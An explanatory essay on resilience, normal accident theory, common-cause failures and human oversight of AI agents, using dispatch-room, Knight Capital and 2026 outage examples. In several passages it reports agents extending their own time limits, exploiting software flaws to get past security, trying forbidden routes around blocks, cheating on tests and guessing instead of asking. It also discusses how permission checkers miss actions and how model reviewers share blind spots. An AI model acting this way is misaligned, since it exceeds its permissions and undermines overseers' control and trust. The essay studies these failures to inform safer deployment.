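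A system is antifragile if it gets better because of stress, which would be a strong form of sustained adaptability. De la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026), from the bank Santander's AI laboratory, looked for early signs of antifragility in *When Stress Becomes Signal*. They tested five designs, ranging from a single agent to teams that debate or vote. The designs assessed the risks of imaginary banks from 50 clean prompts and 500 stressed ones, which contained contradictions, excess detail, ambiguity or out-of-date figures.

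Under stress, every design's quality score from an automatic judge fell by between 32% and 35%. The researchers then worked backwards from the scores to estimate the effective stress on each design. The spreads of these estimates ranged from 0.26 to 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the stress actually applied. The researchers read the difference as a sign that the designs react to stress in varied ways from which a later system could learn.

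That does not show a benefit. De la Chica and colleagues stress that none of the designs learned anything during the test. The team of independent analysts had both the largest gap and the largest fall in quality, so a large gap could simply mean that a design overreacts. Errors in the estimates could also widen the spread, and the model behind them explained less than half of the variation in the judge's scores. The fall in quality is solid evidence about robustness, but the test does not yet measure sustained adaptability.

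### Three objections

The word "resilience" may cover too much to be useful. According to Hollnagel, in *Resilience Engineering*, it first described timber that could take sudden loads without breaking, and the ecologist C. S. Holling applied it to ecosystems in 1973. It now covers things as different as spare data links and staff morale, and Hollnagel's definition is broad enough to include most good management. Woods's answer is to say which sense one means. A specific claim such as "the dispatch room can find capacity for 20 more calls within half an hour" can be tested, unlike "the dispatch room is resilient".

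A more serious problem is that resilience may be visible only in hindsight. Calling a city resilient because it got through a storm doesn't explain how it did so. Woods argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that the capacity to adapt exists before anything goes wrong, so an organisation can look for it in advance. An ambulance service, for example, can count idle ambulances, check whether dispatchers can still work by radio, and study the small surprises that staff already handle well. Some companies that run large digital services deliberately cause small failures to see how their staff and systems respond.

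This reply only partly succeeds. An inspector can confirm that a reserve exists, but not that it will be enough for a surprise nobody has imagined, and a drill tests only what its planners thought of. Most of the evidence for graceful extensibility also comes from case studies, and researchers usually know how a case ended before they study it, so it is easy for them to find resilience in the successes and brittleness in the failures. Forecasts of which of several dispatch rooms would cope, written down before a surprise, would be much better evidence.

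Confidence in recovery can also encourage people to take more risks. The International Risk Governance Center (IRGC, 2018) lists this as a possible drawback of resilience. Similarly, Woods describes how leaders use each improvement to make a system do more, faster and in more complicated ways. If better recovery cuts lasting damage per action to a tenth, but the organisation then trusts its agent with ten times as many actions, the total lasting damage stays the same.

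The same can happen with staffing. If the city decides that the agent makes one of its five dispatchers unnecessary, the room can handle 32 calls an hour with the feed and 24 without it. On a normal evening, with 20 calls an hour, hardly anyone would notice. In the storm, the queue would grow by 36 an hour instead of 30. This is a good reason to decide separately how much an agent may do and how well the organisation can recover, so that gains in recovery don't automatically lead to wider permissions. The city still needs to be able to recover, because storms will happen regardless.

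### Can a single agent be resilient?

Woods thinks the idea applies at every scale. In the abstract of his plenary lecture for IEEE CSS, a society of control engineers, he says that all adaptive systems need graceful extensibility, because they all have limits and regularly meet surprises there. A single agent can have some kinds of resilience. It can retry a failed tool, which is a form of rebound, and cope with altered data formats, which is robustness. It could also warn people that it is close to its limits instead of compensating until it fails.

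Schweitzer, by contrast, treats resilience as a property of whole systems that arises from how their members interact. The household robot study gives this view some support. When the researchers changed the underlying language model, the success rate changed but the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stayed similar, which suggests that the software around the model shapes that pattern. But all three models were small, so this might not hold for the strongest ones.

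Authority limits a single agent's graceful extensibility as much as skill does. In the storm, the supervisor changed the room's priorities and drew on nurses and a neighbouring county. A capable agent might well have thought of both, but it had no permission to do either. But giving it that permission carries a risk. When Sakana AI's research agent unexpectedly ran out of time, it tried to stretch its capacity by extending its own time limit, which nobody wanted it to do. Woods similarly argues that people who take initiative without guidance can end up working at cross-purposes.

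An organisation can get some of the benefit with less of the risk by letting the agent propose such steps to someone who can approve them quickly. In the storm, the agent could have drafted the request to the county at nine o'clock, when it first detected more calls than the room could handle. This would still have required a supervisor with time to read the draft and a county with dispatchers to spare.

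## How a small error becomes a system failure

The failure in the dispatch room began when a mobile link stalled for three minutes. Faults this small happen every day, and nearly all of them are harmless. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow examined why a few grow into disasters. He concluded that some systems will have accidents however good their designers and staff are, and he therefore argued for abandoning nuclear power.

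### Perrow's argument

The first premise is that the parts of some complex systems affect one another in so many hidden ways that nobody can foresee every combination of small failures, or make sense of one while it is happening. Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light had gone out, which suggested to the operators that the valve had closed, but this meant only that the signal to close had been sent. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the reactor, so the operators cut back the emergency supply.

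The second premise is tight coupling, meaning the parts are linked so closely that a failure in one reaches others before anyone can step in. A reactor, for example, keeps producing heat while its operators disagree about how to interpret the instruments, whereas a university can postpone a lecture when the lecturer is ill.

If a system has both properties, a few small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody expected and spread before anyone understands them. Designers can't guard against a combination they haven't thought of. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he considered them built into the system. They could still be rare, and he thought most accidents had simpler causes.

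The argument depends on both premises. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand, while a university is complicated but has plenty of time to correct its mistakes.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital made unintended trades that cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, set out the causes in its 2013 order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

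Knight Capital was adding new code to the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to market. The code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and in 2005 its programmers moved the counter the function used to detect when an order was complete. In July 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

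When the market opened, orders carrying the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders. From 212 orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, but this switched on Power Peg there as well.

This looks like a normal accident, but it supports Perrow's premises better than his conclusion. The old function, the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server were each harmless alone, and the trades went out faster than anyone could understand them. But before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody treated them as alarms. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything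 that could block an order. A limit that blocked orders would have stopped most of the damage, and Knight could have installed one without knowing about Power Peg.

### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled operations for years with few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, 1987) describes one example, flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Planes land in quick succession on a short, moving deck beside fuel and weapons, and the crew is young and constantly changing.

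Perrow had argued that such an organisation faces a dilemma, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires drilled obedience to a central plan. The carriers managed to combine the two. Crews rehearsed constantly, and several people watched each landing. They followed rank in quiet periods, but under pressure whoever knew the job best made the decisions. Even the most junior sailor on deck had the power and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger.

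Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever gone off by accident, but a low accident count can owe a good deal to luck. Sagan found a long run of near misses, some of which safety measures had helped to cause, and he concluded that Perrow's theory fit the history better.

Much of what the aircraft carriers did would suit an organisation with AI agents. Rehearsal should be easier, since a city can run its dispatch agent through a thousand simulated storms overnight. Keeping the human dispatchers' skills fresh is harder, because the people who step in during an emergency on a carrier do the same work every day, while a dispatcher whose agent handles the routine moves may not have allocated an idle ambulance for months.

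### Leveson's control loop

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks proponents of both normal accident theory and high reliability theory mistake reliability for safety. With Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and John Carroll, Leveson argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. The legs and software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander both met their specifications. The lander probably crashed in 1999 because the software mistook a brief signal from the unfolding legs for touchdown and cut the engines well above the ground.

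*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) instead treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, a condition that must always hold. Leveson calls whatever enforces a constraint a controller, whether it is a person, a program or an institution. The controller acts on a process, receives feedback, and uses its model of the process to choose the next action. It can act unsafely by omitting a needed action, taking an action when it is dangerous, taking it at the wrong time, or stopping it too early or too late.

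The match-day failure fits this loop closely:

| Part of the loop | In the dispatch room | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The north always has an ambulance free to leave | The city's rule counted ambulances shown as idle |
| Feedback | The vehicle feed | The link stalled and the feed kept the last status |
| Controller's picture | The agent's list of idle ambulances | Number 7 was on the list but had a patient |
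| Action | The order to move number 4 | The agent sent it when it was dangerous |
| Second controller | The permission check | It used the same feed |
| Human controllers | The dispatcher and the supervisor | One was busy with a caller, the other saw only hourly summaries |

The table requires only that someone ask what would happen if the controller's information were out of date, not that they foresee a football crowd, a stalled link and a cardiac arrest on the same evening. The city could then have set the check to count any ambulance as busy if it had sent no update for sixty seconds, whatever the reason. The drawback is that the agent would stop moving ambulances altogether whenever the whole link went down.

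Perrow could fairly reply that someone still has to think of the constraint, and that a missing one is easy to identify after the accident. But there are far fewer outcomes to prevent than ways to cause them, and Knight had already thought of its $2 million limit and failed only to enforce it.

### Do agents make the premises truer?

Agents add to complexity because they choose their own methods. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to get worse as models improve, because their behaviour will become more complex but no more like a colleague's. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, describe a workshop in March 2026 at which thirty experts tried to identify future risks. One worry was that a failure or a bad setting in one agent could cause failures in others that depend on it. Another was that there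 could be too many interacting parts for a human analyst to reason about. These are expert judgements, and nobody has measured either effect across real organisations.

A deployer can, however, restrict an agent's access. An agent that works on a copy of the data, with five tools and no internet connection, can reach the rest of the organisation only through those tools. A bank can decide which systems its agent may touch, whereas the engineers at Three Mile Island could not decide which pipes heat would pass through. These restrictions work only if the barriers hold. In an incident at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security.

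Speed makes coupling tighter. Suppose an agent starts paying out wrong refunds at one a second, and staff notice after twenty minutes. By then it has paid 1,200. If the company had capped refunds at 30 an hour, it would have paid 10. The cap takes only a few lines of code. The second premise therefore seems weaker for agents than for reactors, because coupling between programs is mostly a choice, and organisations can undo it with queues, delays and limits. But organisations are tempted to remove these safeguards, because they also make honest customers wait for their refunds.

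Perrow's conclusion therefore describes fairly well an organisation that gives a fast agent wide permissions and no limits, but it doesn't hold for agents in general. Isolation and delay cannot fix a mistake that several agents make at once, each in its own compartment.

### When three reviewers amount to one

In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several safeguards together. Suppose three AI reviewers check an agent's work, and each misses 10% of its errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss the same error 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so 10 out of 10,000 errors get through. If all three miss the same errors, 1,000 get through, the same number as with a single reviewer.

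Real reviewers fall somewhere between. Engineers who assess nuclear plants often treat a fixed share of each part's failures as common to all of them:

share of errors that all three miss ≈ shared misses + (each reviewer's other misses)³

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 10 in 10,000 errors get past all three. But if even a tenth of each reviewer's misses are shared, 1% of errors fool all three, and each reviewer separately misses another 9%. The total is then 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%, so 107 errors in 10,000 get through. Hiring more reviewers of the same kind barely helps, because the shared 1% would get past even a hundred of them.

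Language models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More surprisingly, the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

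Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Models' mistakes became more alike as the models grew more capable, and models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. If that trend continues, replacing all three reviewers with better ones would lower the 10% error rate but increase the proportion of errors that the reviewers share.

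These results come mostly from test questions, and some of the agreement may reflect questions that are misleading for everyone. The 60% also cannot be used directly in the formula, because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, while the formula requires the rate at which both are wrong together. A deployer can measure this rate directly by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many get past all the reviewers.

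Buying the reviewer models from three companies probably helps a little. A different kind of check should help more, such as a short program that refuses any payment above a fixed sum, because it has none of a language model's blind spots.

### Failures between agents

Failures can also arise from what agents pass to one another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures found in records of seven multi-agent systems into fourteen types. About a third of the failures arose between agents. In one run, an agent knew what form of username a login required but did not tell the agent logging in, which kept trying the wrong one. Most of the other failures came from how people had set up the system or from weak checking at the end. The study covers systems that were available to researchers and models that are now old, so the proportions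 may have changed.

How a team of agents is organised strongly affects both how much it amplifies errors and how well it performs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, team and task. Agents that worked side by side without checking one another amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. When one agent coordinated the others and reviewed their output, errors were amplified 4.4 times. Coordinated teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

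An AI agent that supervises another agent well in one place may not do so in the next. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiment with an agent that ran a vending machine. With better tools and a second agent as "CEO", the shop did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is an anecdote about two offices, but it is a reason not to treat supervision by another agent as proven after one successful trial.

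### Two outages in November 2026

Two large failures that nobody has linked to AI show how routine changes still get past mature safeguards. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) covers the failure of its email service and many other office services on 12 November. The impact lasted almost 24 hours, according to a summary by the consultancy 365Fanatic, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The cause was a hidden defect in the Windows configuration on the servers that connect users to their email. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, but together with the defect it made servers stop responding. The service then automatically redistributed their traffic.

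Redistributing load usually protects a service, but it also couples the servers tightly. Suppose 100 servers are each 60% busy. If maintenance removes 14, the rest run at 70%. If a defect then stops another 40, the remaining 46 would have to run at 130%, so they fail too. In Microsoft's case, the planned cut was also 14%, and more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* notes that the newer servers in use were more vulnerable than those in the test laboratories, which may be why tests had not revealed the danger. A system meant to contain such failures also did not work, according to Endicott's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

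The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that a contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds then flooded the network, and 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports became unstable. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Texas.

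L3Harris blames two incompatible types of router, while the router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it. The head of the FAA told Congress that the new router had been installed on a flawed fibre-optic line, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). He was surprised that work at one remote site could overwhelm the network, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026).

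Perrow would predict that surprise, but the failure should not have been entirely unexpected. Hanson notes that a technician had already delayed 820 flights in 2009 by setting up a router incorrectly. An investigator using Leveson's approach would ask what stopped one site from sending more messages than the network could handle. Apparently nothing did until L3Harris stepped in. The backup didn't help because, as Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work*, the FAA's backup communications run on the same network, which makes this a clear common-cause failure.

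According to Roda, Microsoft has ruled out AI agents as a cause of its outage. Officials have not linked the ground stop to the AI planning system that the FAA had expanded nationwide three days earlier. Agents could still make such events more common by making more changes. If one routine change in 100,000 sets off a cascade, an organisation that makes 10,000 changes a year can expect a cascade every ten years. If agents raise that to 100,000 changes a year, it can expect one every year.

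### Agents that repair live services

Some engineers want agents to handle outages too. Boris Tane, who has started a company on this premise, proposes that agents respond first when a live service fails and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem.

Hochstein, who writes about software failures, accepts that this will often work but worries about the rare incident that is too complicated for the agent. Tane expects the agent to recognise such an incident and call someone, whereas Hochstein expects it to try a repair that makes things worse, and then perhaps another. People who join in then would have to understand the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs and the behaviour of an agent that may still be changing things. They could end up fighting the agent for control of the service.

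This is a forecast, and Hochstein offers no data on how often it would happen. Knight Capital shows that the mechanism is real and doesn't require AI, since people removed the good code from seven servers. An agent might well have diagnosed the fault faster, but it could also have tried several wrong repairs in the time they took to try one. The limit on how many repairs an agent may attempt before it has to stop and call someone therefore matters at least as much as its skill at repairs.

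## When an agent should act, ask or stop

A cap on repair attempts makes an agent hand over before it can do more damage. Organisations have other ways to deal with uncertainty before an action takes effect, and the dispatch room could have used all of them.

With deferral, the agent hands the decision to a person or another system, for example by asking the dispatcher whether to send number 4 south. Staged permissions sort actions by the harm they could do, so that the agent performs some freely, needs approval for others and can never perform the rest. The city had a simple version, with looser rules for idle ambulances than for busy ones. In a safe reduced mode, an agent does only its less risky work while something is wrong. Once the feed had gone a minute without updates, the agent could have stopped moving ambulances but kept ranking calls. All three measures depend on spare capacity,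 such as a second dispatcher with time to answer.

The city also gave the dispatcher sixty seconds to cancel the move. The weakness of this delay was that the move went ahead if the dispatcher didn't respond. When an agent plans to delete a database, the deletion should be cancelled if nobody responds, because it can nearly always wait until morning. Neither default is safe for an ambulance, since someone in the south could have died if number 4 had stayed in the north.

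### The deferral rule

Suppose a wrong action costs L, asking a person costs c, and the agent is right with probability p. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. If the person is always right, asking costs c. The agent should therefore act when

(1 − p)L < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/L

Suppose a bank's agent is about to release a payment. A wrong payment would cost $10,000, and a reviewer's time costs $20. The agent should act without asking only if it is at least 99.8% sure the payment is right (1 − 20/10,000). If it is 99% sure, it should ask, because acting has an expected cost of $100, five times the cost of the review. If a mistake would cost only $50, as with a small refund, 60% confidence is enough to act.

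Reviewers make mistakes too. If the person errs with probability q, asking costs c + qL, and the rule becomes

p > 1 − q − c/L

With q = 3%, the threshold falls to 96.8%. The agent that is 99% sure should now act, because asking would cost $20 and raise the chance of a wrong payment from 1% to 3%.

### What the rule takes for granted

The second formula assumes that a person's mistake costs as much as the agent's. If reviewers' mistakes cost half as much, perhaps because they are caught and corrected sooner, the threshold rises to 98.3%. The formula also uses one reviewer error rate for every case, although cases that are hard for the agent are probably hard for people too. A reviewer who errs on 3% of all payments might err on 10% of those the agent passes on, which would lower the threshold to 89.8%.

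The rule also needs calibrated confidence. An agent that reports 99.9% confidence but is right 97% of the time will act in cases where it should have asked. Such overconfidence is hard to correct, as Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) show in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* In their model, nobody checks an answer unless the system defers it, so a system that becomes overconfident early on stops asking and collecting the evidence that would correct it. They propose using a deliberately low estimate of p until enough checked cases have come back.

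An organisation that doesn't trust the agent's percentages can set the threshold so that the agent passes on a chosen share of tasks, the ones it is most uncertain about. *LEASH* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer and pass difficult tasks to a stronger agent. The percentages can be wrong as long as they rank cases correctly (discrimination). But this method ignores how much harm a mistake would do, and the stronger agent may make the same mistakes as the weaker one.

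### When the reviewers run out of time

Suppose the bank's agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and defers 5% of them. At ten minutes each, the 50 deferred cases take 8.3 hours to review. Two reviewers with six hours a day each can finish them. If volume triples, the 150 deferred cases take 25 hours, and 78 of them go unreviewed each day.

When volume triples, it is often because something unusual has happened, and an agent should be less confident in unusual cases. If it then defers 10% of decisions, the reviewers need 50 hours and can't keep up when the bank most needs their checks.

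The bank could let the agent decide more cases itself. Saketos and colleagues show that this minimises cost in their model, where the system can only accept an answer or defer it. Their rule has the same form as the one above, but the cost of asking includes the delay that each new question adds to the queue. With a reviewer who never errs, the threshold drops from 99.8% to 95% if a backlog raises that cost from $20 to $500. The agent cannot defer once the queue is full.

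Asking reviewers to hurry has its own drawback, because q is not constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats a person's accuracy as changing with the work they have already done, and limits their workload. The queueing model in *Queue & AI* (2026) predicts that when risky drafts become more common, congestion makes reviewers pass more moderately risky ones without looking. This prediction comes from theory, not from observing real reviewers.

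*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a firm cap on reviewers' daily workload. An institution would plot workload against reviewers' errors, set the cap below the point where errors start to rise, and occasionally plant known errors to check that the cap still works. The cap protects the quality of review, but the institution still has to decide what to do with cases above it. A bank, for example, could hold every large payment until a reviewer is free, which is safer than letting the agent guess but slow for customers.

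Better coordination helps a little. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that put questions to the same person. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the answer may arrive while it does that work. The best order for answering questions depends on all those waiting, so it cannot be found by ranking each agent's question separately. In 864 simulated cases, the paper's method reduced average losses from delay and effort by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct.

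### Staged permissions in practice

The coding agent Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time they stop paying close attention. (The 93% is not proof of carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless.)

Auto mode replaces most of these questions with three tiers. The agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those changes in version control. A second model must approve everything else, including most commands and any change outside the project. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving an action. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the system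 stops the agent and alerts the user.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Cursor, the maker of another coding tool, says its automatic review interrupts the user in about 7% of chats, a figure that measures convenience rather than safety.

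An organisation can also tighten an agent's permissions when conditions get worse. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power often use safe modes that take over when uncertainty passes a threshold. The bank could limit its agent to releasing payments below $50 whenever the review queue exceeds two hours. This trigger does not depend on the agent's estimate of its own reliability, which may be wrong in those conditions. The bank has to design the reduced mode in advance, because stopping halfway through a job can be worse than finishing it.

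### Do agents ask when they should?

Agents often guess instead of asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential facts missing or unclear. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about those facts. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks. Given three attempts, it solved 90.7% with full information but only 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. These drops exaggerate how rarely agents asked, because an agent that missed even one fact failed the task. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing or unclear facts.

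The benchmark also penalises asking too much. An agent that asks fifty questions to fill four of five gaps scores 14.5% for its questioning. Training a smaller model on this kind of score improved both its questions and its results, so the weakness can be reduced.

Under the deferral rule, an agent should become more cautious as p falls and as L rises. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They gave five combinations of model and software 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of code, each worded 32 ways. As the wording went from naming the exact target to something like "the old one", the share of actions that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. Yet the share of runs in which the agents acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%. Raising the stakes had even less effect. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when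 a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when it would spread through a shared system and could not be undone.

The models were fairly small, and the researchers had switched off all requests for confirmation. But *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate test of 17 models, supports the same conclusion. Agents held back correctly in 58.5% of cases where the task would change something and 61.8% where it only called for a report. An organisation therefore cannot rely on an agent to notice that L is large, and has to set the agent's permissions according to the stakes.

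The software around a model also affects how often it asks questions. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own coding tool but in only 10.5% in another, OpenCode. They suspect that OpenAI's tool makes asking a more obvious option.

Agents are worst at asking about rules they have no reason to suspect. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 tasks, with full instructions and with six kinds of gap in the instructions, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the instructions left out the limits on what the agent could do, agents completed 77.5% of tasks, about the same as with full instructions. But they stayed within the limits in only 4.7% of runs, and never did both in the same run. The test is harsh, because agents were judged by rules that nobody had told them. But real instructions also leave out rules, and deferral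 cannot help with a gap that the agent doesn't notice.

Evidence from daily use is more encouraging. In a study of how people use agents, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This finding covers only one product, and the data do not show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments.

### Do agents stop when they should?

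Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks, with the two tasks in each pair differing in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask, for example because two instructions conflict. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, and correctly held back in 59.1% of the tasks where they should refuse or ask. Models that were better at the tasks requiring action were not reliably better at holding back.

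Some agents noticed the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Checking the new booking first would have taken almost no effort. Other agents saw the problem and carried on. In 74% of the failures where the warning appeared only during the work, a tool had already returned the warning before the agent failed.

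In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how long agents keep working after they have evidence that they are stuck. They gave eight models software repair tasks and then blocked the work, for instance by making the files read-only. When only outside help could remove the block, agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. In a few runs, the agent tried forbidden ways around the block, always after it had evidence that it was stuck.

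Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions to use it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7% and the share with forbidden attempts from 3.89% to 0.68%. A small drawback was that in ten runs, agents gave up on a fault that would have cleared if they had retried. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool. On a separate set of tasks, automatic reminders of the evidence raised its handover rate from 16.3% to 42.5%.

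An agent's handover report may leave out information the recipient needs. An AI judge rated 74.1% of the agents' reports as sufficient for someone to act on. Nearly all named the obstacle and the help needed, but more than a third did not fully explain what the agent had already done or checked.

An agent may carry on even after it recognises that it is getting nowhere. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept querying sources they had judged useless, even when they could see a running count of those judgements. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tests that they could pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger ones generally cheated more. A fixed limit on attempts, enforced by software outside the model, works whether or not the agent concludes that it should stop.

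### Losses that nobody can price

When L is large, its exact value has little effect on the choice between acting and asking. This matters because the deferral rule needs a figure for L, and critics can fairly object that no one can put a price on a death or the loss of every patient record. With q = 3% and c = $20, raising L from $10,000 to $1 million moves the threshold only from 96.8% to just under 97%. At very large losses, the cost of asking is negligible, and the decision should go to whichever of the agent and the reviewer is less likely to be wrong.

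The rule leaves out a third option, not taking the action at all. At L = $1 million, the expected loss from a reviewer who errs 3% of the time is $30,000 per decision. If the action would gain the bank only $500, neither the agent nor the reviewer should take it.

Estimating p is harder than estimating L. If an agent gets n independent cases right in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Supporting the 99.8% threshold therefore takes about 1,500 faultless cases, and an error rate of one in a million takes three million. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a rate that no programme of test flights could confirm. Even experienced agents may still need to ask for help. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that agents must keep asking at a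 steady rate or risk catastrophe.

The alternative is a fixed prohibition, such as "the agent may never delete the backups". A prohibition requires no estimate of p, and it still works when the reviewers are busy. Ji and colleagues suggest enforcing such limits in the operating system, which can block a destructive command whatever led the model to issue it.

Each prohibition will sometimes block an action that was needed. This matters little when an agent is forbidden to delete backups, because a person can delete them later. In the dispatch room, someone could die as a result. If the city forbade its agent to move the last ambulance out of the north, the rule would still apply on a night when the north was quiet and a stand had collapsed at the stadium. The city would need a person who could lift the ban within seconds.

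## What a human overseer needs

The person who can lift a ban within seconds also has to know when to lift it. Many organisations justify using an agent by arguing that, although it will make mistakes, the system as a whole is safe because someone like her is watching and can step in. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems for similar reasons.

Passi and Singh set four conditions for human oversight. The overseer must know enough about what the agent can do and how it fails, see enough of what it is doing, have meaningful control over how it works, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three conditions, because a pause button does not help an overseer who cannot tell when to press it.

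### The same evening with one condition missing

Suppose the dispatcher is free at 18:10 and reads the notice about number 4 at once. Her screen shows that number 7's last update was three minutes ago, but nobody has told her that the feed keeps showing an old status when the link stalls. Because she lacks that knowledge, she assumes nothing has changed and lets number 4 go.

Now suppose she knows about stalled links, but the screen doesn't show how old the status is. This time she lacks observation, because "Idle" looks the same whether it is three seconds old or three minutes old, and she has no reason to doubt it.

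With both, she cancels the move. But the agent still lists ambulance 7 as idle, so a minute later it plans the same move again. She lacks control because she can cancel a move but cannot correct the list or suspend the agent, and sooner or later a notice will appear while she is busy.

More time alone would probably not have been enough for the dispatcher that evening. She was busy the first time, but if she had looked up, she would have seen two idle ambulances in the north, and a second dispatcher watching the same screen would probably have let number 4 go too.

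Passi and Singh found that companies building agents mostly give overseers ways to intervene, and sometimes ways to control the agent, but neglect what overseers need to know and observe. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. These overseers risk becoming moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for a system they had little control over.

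### Fruit flies and missing steps

The computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork turns ordinary research into repeatable tests for agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The team runs the agents under set conditions and then examines their results and logs, rather than watching them continuously.

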